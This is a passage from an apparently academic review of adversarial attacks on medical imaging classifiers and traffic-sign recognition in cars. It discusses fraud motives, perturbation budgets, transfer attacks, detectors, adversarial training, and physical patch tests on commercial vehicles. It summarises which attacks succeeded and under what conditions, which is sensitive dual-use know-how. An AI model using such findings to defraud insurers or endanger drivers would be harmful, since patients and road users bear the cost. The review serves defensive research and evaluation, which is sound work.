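*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) argues that the US healthcare system gives people motive and opportunity to carry out such attacks. It cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to diagnostic codes, and some hospitals and doctors already choose codes that pay more than they should. If insurers start to require an algorithm's confirmation of a diagnosis, a clinic could alter the scan to get that confirmation. A drug company could do the same with the scans in a clinical trial. Cancer drugs earn a median of $1.67 billion in the four years after approval, according to one study the paper cites.

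Finlayson and colleagues give a reason for a fraudster to alter a patient's own scan rather than submit one from a sicker patient, which is the simpler attack Gilmer and colleagues would propose. They say retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each one with the patient's earlier images. An adversarial change leaves those personal features intact. Medicine therefore fits the standard threat model better than most applications do, because the attacker submits an image file, can edit every pixel, and needs the result to look like the same patient. Medical images also have standard positions and exposures, so the attack doesn't have to survive changes in lighting or angle, as it would on a road sign.

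The fraud scenarios are still largely predictions, and a dishonest clinic can enter a false code without knowing anything about machine learning. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, think an altered image could be harder to detect than a false code. But Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that if a doctor also looks at the scan, a change nobody can see should have little effect on the diagnosis. A doctor's review is weakest in borderline cases, where specialists disagree and nobody can easily prove that the algorithm was wrong.

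Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether users have a reason to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input unnoticed. A billing system might meet both conditions. Users of a tool that only helps radiologists decide which scans to read first probably have much less reason to manipulate the output.

### How small a change is enough

Ma and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. All the images were 224 by 224 pixels, and none of the networks had adversarial training. The table shows their accuracy under white-box attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255.

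| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 75,397 | 53,219 | 18,438 |
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| One-step attack | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

PGD reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to below 1% even with a perturbation budget of 0.3/255. Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than ordinary photographs, which they say often need a budget above 8/255.

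That comparison overstates the relative fragility of the medical networks. The 8/255 comes from another group's targeted attacks on ImageNet, which had to produce one particular wrong answer out of 999, whereas with two classes there is only one wrong answer. Lorenz and colleagues' attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks are a closer comparison because AutoAttack could produce any wrong answer. At 1/255, it succeeded on at least 98% of images. By that standard, medical networks are about as fragile as others. They look more fragile than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where AutoAttack at 1/255 succeeded on 56% of images, but the square-root law predicts a difference in that direction from image size alone.

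The chest X-ray network may also have performed poorly before it was attacked. Without any attack, its AUC was only 0.61, despite an accuracy of 94%. This can happen if most test images show healthy lungs and the network has learned little more than to label images healthy. If so, the success of attacks on it is weak evidence that a good diagnostic system would be as easy to fool.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility of medical networks. The first is texture. They mapped the parts of each image where a small change would most affect the loss, and in some medical images these covered a much larger area than in photographs, including tissue unrelated to the diagnosis. They give more weight to the second explanation, that ResNet-50 is too complex for such simple tasks. When they moved images step by step in two adversarial directions, the loss rose very steeply around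 the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs. They showed this for a handful of images and did not train a simpler network to see whether the steepness went away.

For *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained four ResNets with 8 to 50 layers and a plain network with five convolutional layers. All five started from random weights and were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels. After ordinary training, their clean accuracy was similar, between 95% and 97.5%. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The attack budgets for the ordinary networks were 1 for chest X-rays, 0.1 for skin photographs and 2 for retinal scans, probably in steps of 1/255. The budgets for the adversarially trained networks were larger, at 10, 1 and 4.

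| Network and training | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, ordinary | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8, ordinary | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-8, adversarial | 82.1% | 82.4% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 61.1% | 74.9% | 68.0% |

The five-layer network did far better than the other ordinary networks, but Rodriguez and colleagues chose to tabulate the budgets at which the gap was widest. Complexity also may not explain the gap. The five-layer network has wide filters that double in number at each layer, giving it about 8.5 million weights, so it is shallow but not especially small. It also lacks the ResNets' skip connections. Deeper ResNets weren't always less robust. On skin photographs, ResNet-50 was slightly more robust than ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. The experiment used only two attacks,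 both gradient-based, so some of the five-layer network's apparent robustness could come from gradients that are hard to follow.

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that hospitals without the expertise to defend their models use the smallest one with adequate accuracy. Adversarial training helps much more than choosing a small model. On chest X-rays, the adversarially trained ResNet-8 kept 82% accuracy at ten times the attack budget that had reduced the ordinarily trained one to 15%. After adversarial training, the best model size depended on the dataset, with ResNet-8 ahead on chest X-rays and ResNet-50 ahead on retinal scans. The finding that adversarial training works carried over to all three tasks, but a developer could not have relied on a ranking of architectures from one medical task when working on another.

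### Easy to detect, at least for now

Ma and colleagues were surprised to find that simple detectors caught nearly all their attacks. One detector measures how close an image's logits $z(x)$ lie to those of the training images $X_k$ in the class that the network chose:

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image stops counting as close. A low density means that the image is unusual for its class. This density measure, by Feinman and colleagues, had failed on CIFAR-10, but on the medical images it told attacked images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.99 for every attack and dataset. A random forest that used the network's internal activations did almost as well, with an AUC of at least 0.98.

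Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a medical image normally activates only a small part of the network's deeper layers, so the change stands out when an attack activates other parts too. In a photograph of a cat, an attack moved the network's attention from the ear to the face, but in medical images attacks moved it from the diseased area to areas unrelated to the disease.

A result from CIFAR-10 therefore did not hold for medical images, and the difference favoured the defender. But the attacker did not try to avoid the detectors, a weakness also present in Lorenz's experiments. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack confined to the diseased area might fool both the network and the detector. The test set for skin photographs also had only 107 images, too few to tell whether the detector would raise false alarms on 1% of patients or 3%.

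### What the attacker has to know

An attacker outside a hospital usually can't read the parameters of its software. Bortsova and colleagues therefore studied transfer attacks, which are designed on a substitute network, and varied how much the substitute had in common with the target. The networks checked retinal photographs 512 pixels wide for eye disease, chest X-rays 256 pixels wide for 14 conditions, and tissue slides for cancer that had spread to lymph nodes.

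The perturbation budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 (about 2.6/255), the largest of several tried that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. The table shows the target network's AUC when both networks were trained on the same medical images.

| Networks | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
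| Same design, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, both from scratch | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different design, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different design, both from scratch | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs and X-rays, pretraining on ImageNet made images altered to fool one network much more likely to fool another, even one of a different design. Two pretrained networks start with features learned from the same ImageNet photographs and probably keep many of those features, so the same changes tend to fool both. On tissue slides, pretraining made the attack less effective. It also hadn't improved performance on unaltered slides, which suggests that those networks kept little of what they had learned from ImageNet.

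The attack's strength also depended on the attacker's training data. When the target was a retinal network trained from scratch, an attacker with the same 39,000 training images and the same network design lowered its AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. The AUC fell only to 0.56 when the attacker had a different set of 39,000 images from the same source, and to 0.75 when the attacker had half as many. When the attacker also used a different network design, the attack had little effect, lowering the AUC to 0.80.

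Keeping training data private protects a pretrained network much less than one trained from scratch. Bortsova and colleagues trained a retinal network on about 3,900 images to imitate a small hospital, then attacked it using a substitute network of the same design trained on other patients' images. With pretraining, the attack reduced the AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. Without pretraining, the AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but that network was close to useless before the attack.

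An attacker may not need medical images to fool a medical classifier. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022), Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto used 100,000 ImageNet photographs and access to the medical network to build universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. A pattern with 4% of the $\ell_2$ norm of a typical image changed about 80% of a network's answers on skin photographs. Another made a network classify most chest X-rays as normal. Training the networks from scratch reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

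These results make attacks by anyone outside the hospital look harder than the white-box scores suggest. Bortsova and colleagues observe that their changes to the images often became visible before they did the most damage, and question whether medical systems are as easy to attack as Ma and colleagues claim. They advise developers to keep some design and data details private, and to consider custom architectures and random starting weights instead of pretraining. This conflicts with the guidance by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, who want defences to hold even if the attacker knows how they work, though Bortsova and colleagues offer secrecy only as an addition to other defences. Avoiding pretraining also lowered the AUC on retinal photographs from 0.94 to 0.86, a loss that affects every patient, whether or not the system is attacked.

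### Adversarial training on 32-pixel medical images

The medical study closest to CIFAR-10 research is *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, by Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026). They trained WideResNets without pretraining on five MedMNIST datasets, after shrinking the images from 64 to 32 pixels a side. The image size, network type and training method were therefore close to those of a typical CIFAR-10 experiment, and the main difference was the subject of the images.

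They wanted to know whether medical networks rely on nonrobust features, patterns that help to predict the class but that people can't interpret and a tiny change can reverse. To find out, they repeated an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues had run on ordinary photographs in 2019. They trained a network normally and kept the training images $x_i$ that it classified correctly. For each one they picked a random class $t_i$ and used 100 steps of PGD, within a budget of 4/255, to find a change $\delta_i$ that made the network answer $t_i$. They then stored the altered image with that label:

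$$\hat{\mathcal{D}} = \{(x_i + \delta_i,\; t_i)\}$$

To a specialist, this new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. For example, a slide of healthy tissue might be labelled "tumour", and only the faint pattern added by the attack matches that label. Mouton and colleagues trained a second network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. If the faint patterns had been meaningless, the second network would have done no better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy was 59.2% on PathMNIST, which has nine types of tissue and where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. It also beat guessing on the other three sets.

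So these networks use real signals that people can't see, and a defence that makes a network ignore those signals should lower its clean accuracy. To measure this effect, Mouton and colleagues trained more networks with TRADES and attacked them with AutoAttack, both at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They also searched for good training settings for every kind of model, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences.

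| Dataset | Type of image | Clean balanced accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue slides | 76.1% | 57.5% | 76% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% | 88% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% | 81% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT scans | 73.7% | 67.9% | 92% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% | 87% |

Networks with ordinary training scored almost zero under the same attack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points, including drops from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OctMNIST. Adversarial training also improves robustness and lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

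The medical scores can't be compared with those on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where robust models keep an average of 61% of their correct answers under attack, because the leaderboard's perturbation budget is twice as large and two of the medical datasets have only two classes. Some of the medical scores are also imprecise. Robust accuracy on BreastMNIST, for example, has a standard error of about 4 points because the test set is small. When Mouton and colleagues repeated the training at 8/255, clean accuracy fell slightly further and the overall pattern stayed the same.

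Hospitals are likely to care more about blurred or noisy scans than about attackers. Mouton and colleagues therefore tested the same networks on MedMNIST-C (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), which corrupts the MedMNIST test images with noise, blur, contrast changes, compression and other effects. The adversarially trained networks did better on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Adversarial training raised average balanced accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on OctMNIST. OctMNIST has four classes, so the ordinary network's 27.7% was barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

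Whether the gain is worth the loss on clean images depends on how often corrupted images occur. If a share $p$ of a hospital's tissue slides is as badly corrupted as those in MedMNIST-C, the robust PathMNIST network has the higher average accuracy when

$$76.1\,(1-p) + 45.8\,p > 88.6\,(1-p) + 24.9\,p$$

This holds when $p$ is above about 37%, or about 24% for OctMNIST. Few hospitals would tolerate such poor images that often, and an accuracy of 46% on tissue slides would be unacceptable in any case. A better use of the result might be to detect corrupted images and repeat the scan.

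Training on the corruptions themselves may be an easier way to resist them. Mouton and colleagues did not try this, and they acknowledge that it could narrow the gap. On MNIST-C, such training worked well, but mainly against the corruptions it included. Mouton and colleagues also stress that their shifts are artificial and their images still low-resolution. Scanners, patients and habits all change at once in a new hospital, and Taori's results on ImageNet suggest that artificial corruptions are a poor guide to such natural shifts.

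### Larger medical images

Researchers could repeat Mouton's experiment on the larger versions of MedMNIST, which contain the same images at up to 224 pixels a side. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends at higher resolution but have not tested this. The results on seeds and food suggest that adversarial training would still help and that a smaller change per pixel would fool the network. The loss of accuracy on clean images is harder to predict. Larger images show more real signs of disease, which a robust network could use, but they can also contain more of the faint patterns that it has to ignore.

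In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked medical images at 224 pixels, including three MedMNIST datasets. They tested seven networks with seven attacks at five perturbation budgets. The attack success rate hardly changed as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. For convolutional networks under white-box attack, it stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. They conclude that attack success is almost unrelated to the size of the perturbation.

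A more likely explanation is that the networks had never learned the medical tasks. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them, and counted an attack as successful if the answer was wrong afterwards. Such a network will get most skin diseases wrong with or without an attack. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, who did fine-tune their networks, accuracy fell steeply as the attack budget grew. The study by Curl and colleagues therefore can't show how vulnerability changes with image size, even though its images are large enough.

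Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, came closer to clinical conditions. They compared seven training methods on 225-pixel chest X-rays and 1,024-pixel mammograms, and five of the seven on 255-pixel lung ultrasound images. The mammogram networks were unusually hard to attack. Even the network with ordinary training stayed above 50% accuracy up to an attack budget of 5, and the researchers suggest that high resolution makes attacks harder.

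Their budgets are probably $\ell_2$ lengths on a scale from 0 to 1, and in that case the result is less surprising. Spread evenly over a grey image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a change of length 5 alters each pixel by

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1{,}048{,}576}} \approx 0.0049 \approx \frac{1.2}{255}$$

This is close to the 1/255 at which Ma's networks failed completely. But changing every value in a 224-pixel colour image by 1/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of only 1.5. Like the larger seed and food images, the mammogram network looks robust when the budget limits the $\ell_2$ length of the change and fragile when it limits the change per pixel. The tasks and networks also differ, so resolution may not be the cause.

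In these experiments, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on ultrasound but not on X-rays. The 3,119 ultrasound frames come from only 195 videos. Unless the test frames came from videos kept out of training, they may closely resemble the training frames, and all the ultrasound scores may be too high.

### Rankings of medical models

The ranking of training methods varied with the type of scan. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues propose RTDA, which trains on attacked images and also rewards the network for giving similar answers to clean, attacked and artificially varied versions of a scan. Against strong attacks on X-rays, plain adversarial training beat RTDA by 3 to 5 points. On mammograms, RTDA led at every perturbation budget up to 8, while plain adversarial training improved on no defence by no more than about 5 points at most budgets.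 Plain adversarial training led again on ultrasound.

One of the methods, RobustAugMix, came from research on CIFAR-10, where it resisted many corruptions and kept reasonable adversarial robustness. On ultrasound, its accuracy fell to around 30% under the strongest attack, while RTDA stayed above 70%. This suggests that CIFAR-10 results may be a poor basis for choosing a medical defence, but the evidence concerns only one method. A proper comparison of rankings would require training the same defences on CIFAR-10 and on clinical images with matching budgets, which none of these medical studies did. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) includes a benchmark of adversarially trained diagnosis models, which could supply the medical half of such a comparison.

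A network's ranking can also change with the kind of test. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven MedMNIST sets, with 50 images per class and five seeds. They ranked the networks on each set and averaged the ranks, so scores can range from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Network | Clean images | Common corruptions | PGD |
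|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.86 |

The models ranked in the same order on clean and corrupted images, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 finding that clean accuracy predicts accuracy on most kinds of shifted images. Under PGD attack, ABMIL moved from third to first.

ABMIL's lead is not a reason to choose it for security, because none of the networks had adversarial training and all of them did very badly under attack. On retinal scans, ABMIL came first with an F1 score of 0.04 out of 1. When nearly all models fail, as the undefended networks in NAS-Bench-201 did, their ranking may be close to accidental. Scores on clean images were also low, since 50 images per class is very little training data. The agreement between results on clean and corrupted images is more useful to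 a hospital because, as Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero argue, small medical models are more likely to be given blurred images or images from a different scanner than to be attacked by someone who knows their parameters.

Real scans from other hospitals would be a better test than artificial blur, but researchers seldom use them. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a review of 516 published studies of AI for diagnosing medical images, which found that fewer than 6% of them tested their models on data from outside the original source.

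## Evidence from driving

A car's camera photographs the same road sign dozens of times as the car approaches. An attacker who can't edit those photographs has to change the sign itself, with stickers or a printed poster, and the change has to work at many distances and in different light. The car's software also does much more than classify images. Researchers have attacked it at several stages, and an attack that works at one stage often fails at the next.

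### From a cropped sign to the brakes

Much of the research starts with a classifier for cropped signs, such as those in GTSRB. The attacker only has to make the classifier assign the wrong class. Digital attacks are strongest in this setting because the attacker can set each pixel exactly. In a physical attack, the printer, sunlight and camera angle alter the adversarial pattern before it reaches the classifier.

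A car needs a detector, which searches the whole frame for objects and draws a box around each one. The detector proposes many overlapping boxes with confidence scores, drops those below a threshold and keeps the best of the rest. To hide a sign, the attacker must push every box around it below the threshold. Distance can help either side. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with width

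$$s = \frac{fL}{D}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length. At 40 m the sign is only a quarter as wide as at 10 m. A patch on it loses its fine detail, but the detector may also miss a sign that small without any attack.

Tracking software then links detections from one frame to the next. It typically starts a track after a few detections in a row and deletes it after $R$ misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in each frame independently with probability $q$, the chance that it hides the sign throughout a given run of $R$ frames is $q^R$. For $q = 0.7$, this is 12% when $R$ is 6 and less than one in a million when $R$ is 40. Tracking can also help the attacker, because scattered misses may prevent a track from ever starting.

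Finally, the planning software has to brake the car in time. A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At 35 mph that is about 20 m with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 36 m with gentler braking (3.4 m/s²). Failing to detect the sign therefore matters only at distances greater than this and within the detector's normal range. Higher speeds and gentler braking favour the attacker, because the car has to recognise the sign from farther away, when it appears smaller.

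### The early dispute

Eykholt and colleagues released the best-known early attack in 2017 and published it in 2018. They misled sign classifiers by putting printed black-and-white stickers on traffic signs, according to *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Lu, Sibai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about detectors in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Altered signs seen from varying distances did not fool the detectors they tested.

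The two findings were compatible, since one concerned classifiers and the other detectors. But later in 2017, three of the four researchers who had reported the reassuring result about detectors published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists that work among the attacks that succeeded in hiding real signs.

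Eykholt's group also extended its attack, RP2, to detectors. Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the test in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) and measured a success rate of 61.0%. They give the original rate as 63.5% at distances up to 30 feet. But 30 feet is about 9 m, and a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 10 m to stop even with hard braking. A car that had recognised the sign from farther away would already be stopping when it came within that range.

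Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested a production car on a track in the Negev desert. Without access to the car's recognition software, they altered speed limit signs so that the car would read a different limit, and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap.

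The 40% success rate applies only to selected signs. Morgulis and colleagues started with about 1,500 candidates, photographed them on a television screen, and kept about 100 that reliably fooled a separate classifier. They then chose by hand which signs to print. The success rate for an unselected sign would probably be much lower, but an attacker can make the same selection and needs only one sign that works.

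Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the car showed no speed limit at all, although an attacker who wanted to hide the sign would call that a success. They counted an attack as successful if it froze the recognition system for about a minute.

Morgulis and colleagues developed their adversarial signs on GTSRB classifiers with inputs of 32 by 32 and 128 by 128 pixels. They expected changes made at the larger size to scale up better to a full-size sign, but found no strong evidence for this. Vulnerabilities found in small-image classifiers can therefore sometimes carry over to a real car.

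### Real signs and artificial signs

Track tests can cover only a few signs, so to test thousands, researchers usually paste patches into images digitally, often without matching the sign's angle or lighting. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic benchmark from 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. They estimated each sign's viewing angle, brightness and contrast so that a digital patch would look stuck to the sign. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch.

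They then attacked three detectors with full knowledge of their parameters, using one patch design for each type of sign. For comparison, they also put patches on artificial signs pasted into random scenes, as earlier studies had done. The table shows the attack success rate, counting only signs that the detector had found before the attack. The small patch was 10 by 10 inches, and the large one was two patches of 10 by 20 inches.

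| Detector and training | Small patch, artificial signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, artificial signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF, ordinary | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO, ordinary | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarial | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
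| DINO, adversarial | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The artificial test overstated the attack's success for every detector and both patch sizes. Lighting accounted for much of this, since success rates on ordinary detectors rose by 14 to 23 percentage points without the lighting adjustment. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less dangerous than researchers had believed, but the large patches still made ordinary detectors miss or misidentify more than 80% of signs. People can easily see those patches, but a driver who relies on the car may not be looking.

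The artificial test also did poorly at predicting which types of sign were easiest to attack, but it ranked the six detectors more accurately. Kendall's tau between their artificial and real rankings is 0.6 for both patch sizes, and unrelated rankings would agree this well only about one time in fifteen. A ranking of models can therefore partly carry over even when the scores and the ranking of targets don't.

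### When a missed sign changes what the car does

REAP measures only the detector's performance. Wang, Luo and colleagues studied how often missed detections make a car run a stop sign. They printed attacked signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. They then ran a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control software, and randomly removed detections in each distance range to match the share missed on the road.

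Across five combinations of attack and detector, the attacks hid the stop sign in 45% of cases on average. The simulated car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten trials at each speed. In one combination, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before a car at 30 mph has to start braking. At that rate, the chance of missing the sign in six frames in a row is less than one in a million if frames are independent.

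The highest attack success rate, 71.2% for RP2 against the YOLO v2 detector, is also misleading because of how the study calculated it. The table shows how often the detector found each sign.

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

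The 71.2% is the attacked sign's average miss rate over nine distance ranges, including five in which the detector never found even the unaltered sign. The same calculation gives 66.4% for the unaltered sign. Most of the attack's apparent success therefore came from the detector's usual failure to detect distant signs, and beyond 10 m the attacked sign was slightly easier to detect than the unaltered one.

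The attacks caused more violations when Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the car's tracker settings and braking strength. Across six combinations at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all of them with gentler braking. An attack that used a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs. The finding that attacks had no effect on driving is therefore specific to stop signs and to a car that brakes hard.

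Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the stop sign attacks to focus on the distances at which the car still has time to stop. The table shows results before and after the redesign, at the highest speed they reported for each attack.

| Attack and detector | Success at all distances | Success at critical distances | Stop sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2, 25 mph | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% |
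| FTE, YOLO v3, 30 mph | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 35 mph | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 100% |

A gain of about 20 points in average success completely changed the outcome because most of the gain came at the critical distances. At 25 mph, the two redesigned FTE attacks were weaker, causing violations in 40% and 10% of runs. The one that caused violations in 40% of runs had almost the same average success (70.4%) as the original RP2 attack, which caused none, so average success on a detector is a poor predictor of what the car will do.

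The simulation may underestimate how well both the original and the redesigned attacks work, because it removes detections independently in each frame. The tracker drops a sign only after missing it for many frames in a row, which glare or a bad viewing angle might cause in practice.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the redesigned attack outdoors with a newer detector. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m, but hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, all frames between 8 and 4 m, and 46% within 4 m. In a simulator, the car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time. It always stopped safely without an attack, but missed more stops at higher speeds when the sign was attacked. At 40 km/h, it missed over half of its stops when the patch's brightness partly matched the surroundings and more than 10% when it fully matched.

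### The test of commercial cars

The simulated cars may remember signs differently from the cars people buy, so many of the researchers who ran the 2023 simulations later tested commercial systems. Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't say which four, but each is a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 or Hyundai Tucson.

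The researchers tested two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five recognition functions to attack. They tested each function against three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), each developed separately on two academic detectors, for a total of 30 combinations. The attacker had no access to the cars' software, so these were all transfer attacks.

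The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 m from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or just as the car passed a speed limit sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

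Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect on any of the three runs and two succeeded on all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks on academic models. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both signs.

| Car | Signs it recognises | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Attacks that worked |
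|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | Yes | 2 of 6 on stop signs, 0 of 6 on speed limits |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Wang, Xie and colleagues propose memory as the explanation. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car could recognise the sign.

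Memory can't be the whole explanation, because C1 resisted every attack without it, and the only car that an attack fooled, C2, has it. The cars' recognition software may also differ from the academic detectors in ways that make attacks transfer badly, but Wang, Xie and colleagues could not check because the manufacturers keep the software secret.

To include memory in laboratory tests, they propose two new measures. Suppose that an attack is tested over a distance $d$, divided into $n$ equal parts, and that it succeeds in a share $f_i$ of frames in part $i$. If the car needs to see a sign for a time $t$ to remember it, and travels at speed $v$, it has about $m = d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The success rates for hiding a real sign and for making the car see a false one are then

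$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

A hiding attack has to succeed every time the car has a chance to detect the object, but a false sign has to fool the car only once. If each attack succeeds in half of all frames and the car has five chances, the hiding attack works 3% of the time and the false sign works 97% of the time.

When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied these measures to academic detectors, the average success rate of hiding attacks used as transfer attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. Much of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% may therefore come from counting frames for one figure and passes for the other. The new measures also reversed the ranking of two attacks from the same paper. The hiding attack had the higher success rate per frame, but when memory was included, it succeeded 12.4% of the time as a transfer attack,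 compared with 64.2% for the false sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, so it is still a prediction that false signs are more dangerous than hiding attacks.

Both formulas multiply the chances as if they were independent. If an attack tends to succeed or fail for a whole approach, SysHA is too low.

The test speed may have made the cars look safer than they are. Over 30 m, a car that needs one second to remember a sign has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. By the formula, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames at every distance would hide the sign 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% of the time at 30 mph. But remembering the sign would probably have defeated the patch in the outdoor test by Wu, Guo and colleagues, since the detector could see the sign clearly until it was 12 m away.

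Three runs per combination are also very few, because an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three about one time in sixteen. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of new US cars with sign recognition, but this figure counts all sales of the five possible brands. They tested only four, and one model may not represent its whole brand.

Even so, the study shows that laboratory results can either overstate or understate the danger to real cars. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from C2 on every run. A manufacturer relying on the published average would overestimate the danger to most of these functions and badly underestimate the danger to one. The test recorded only what the car displayed, so it doesn't show whether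 a car that steers and brakes for itself would have run the stop sign.

### Do defences carry over?

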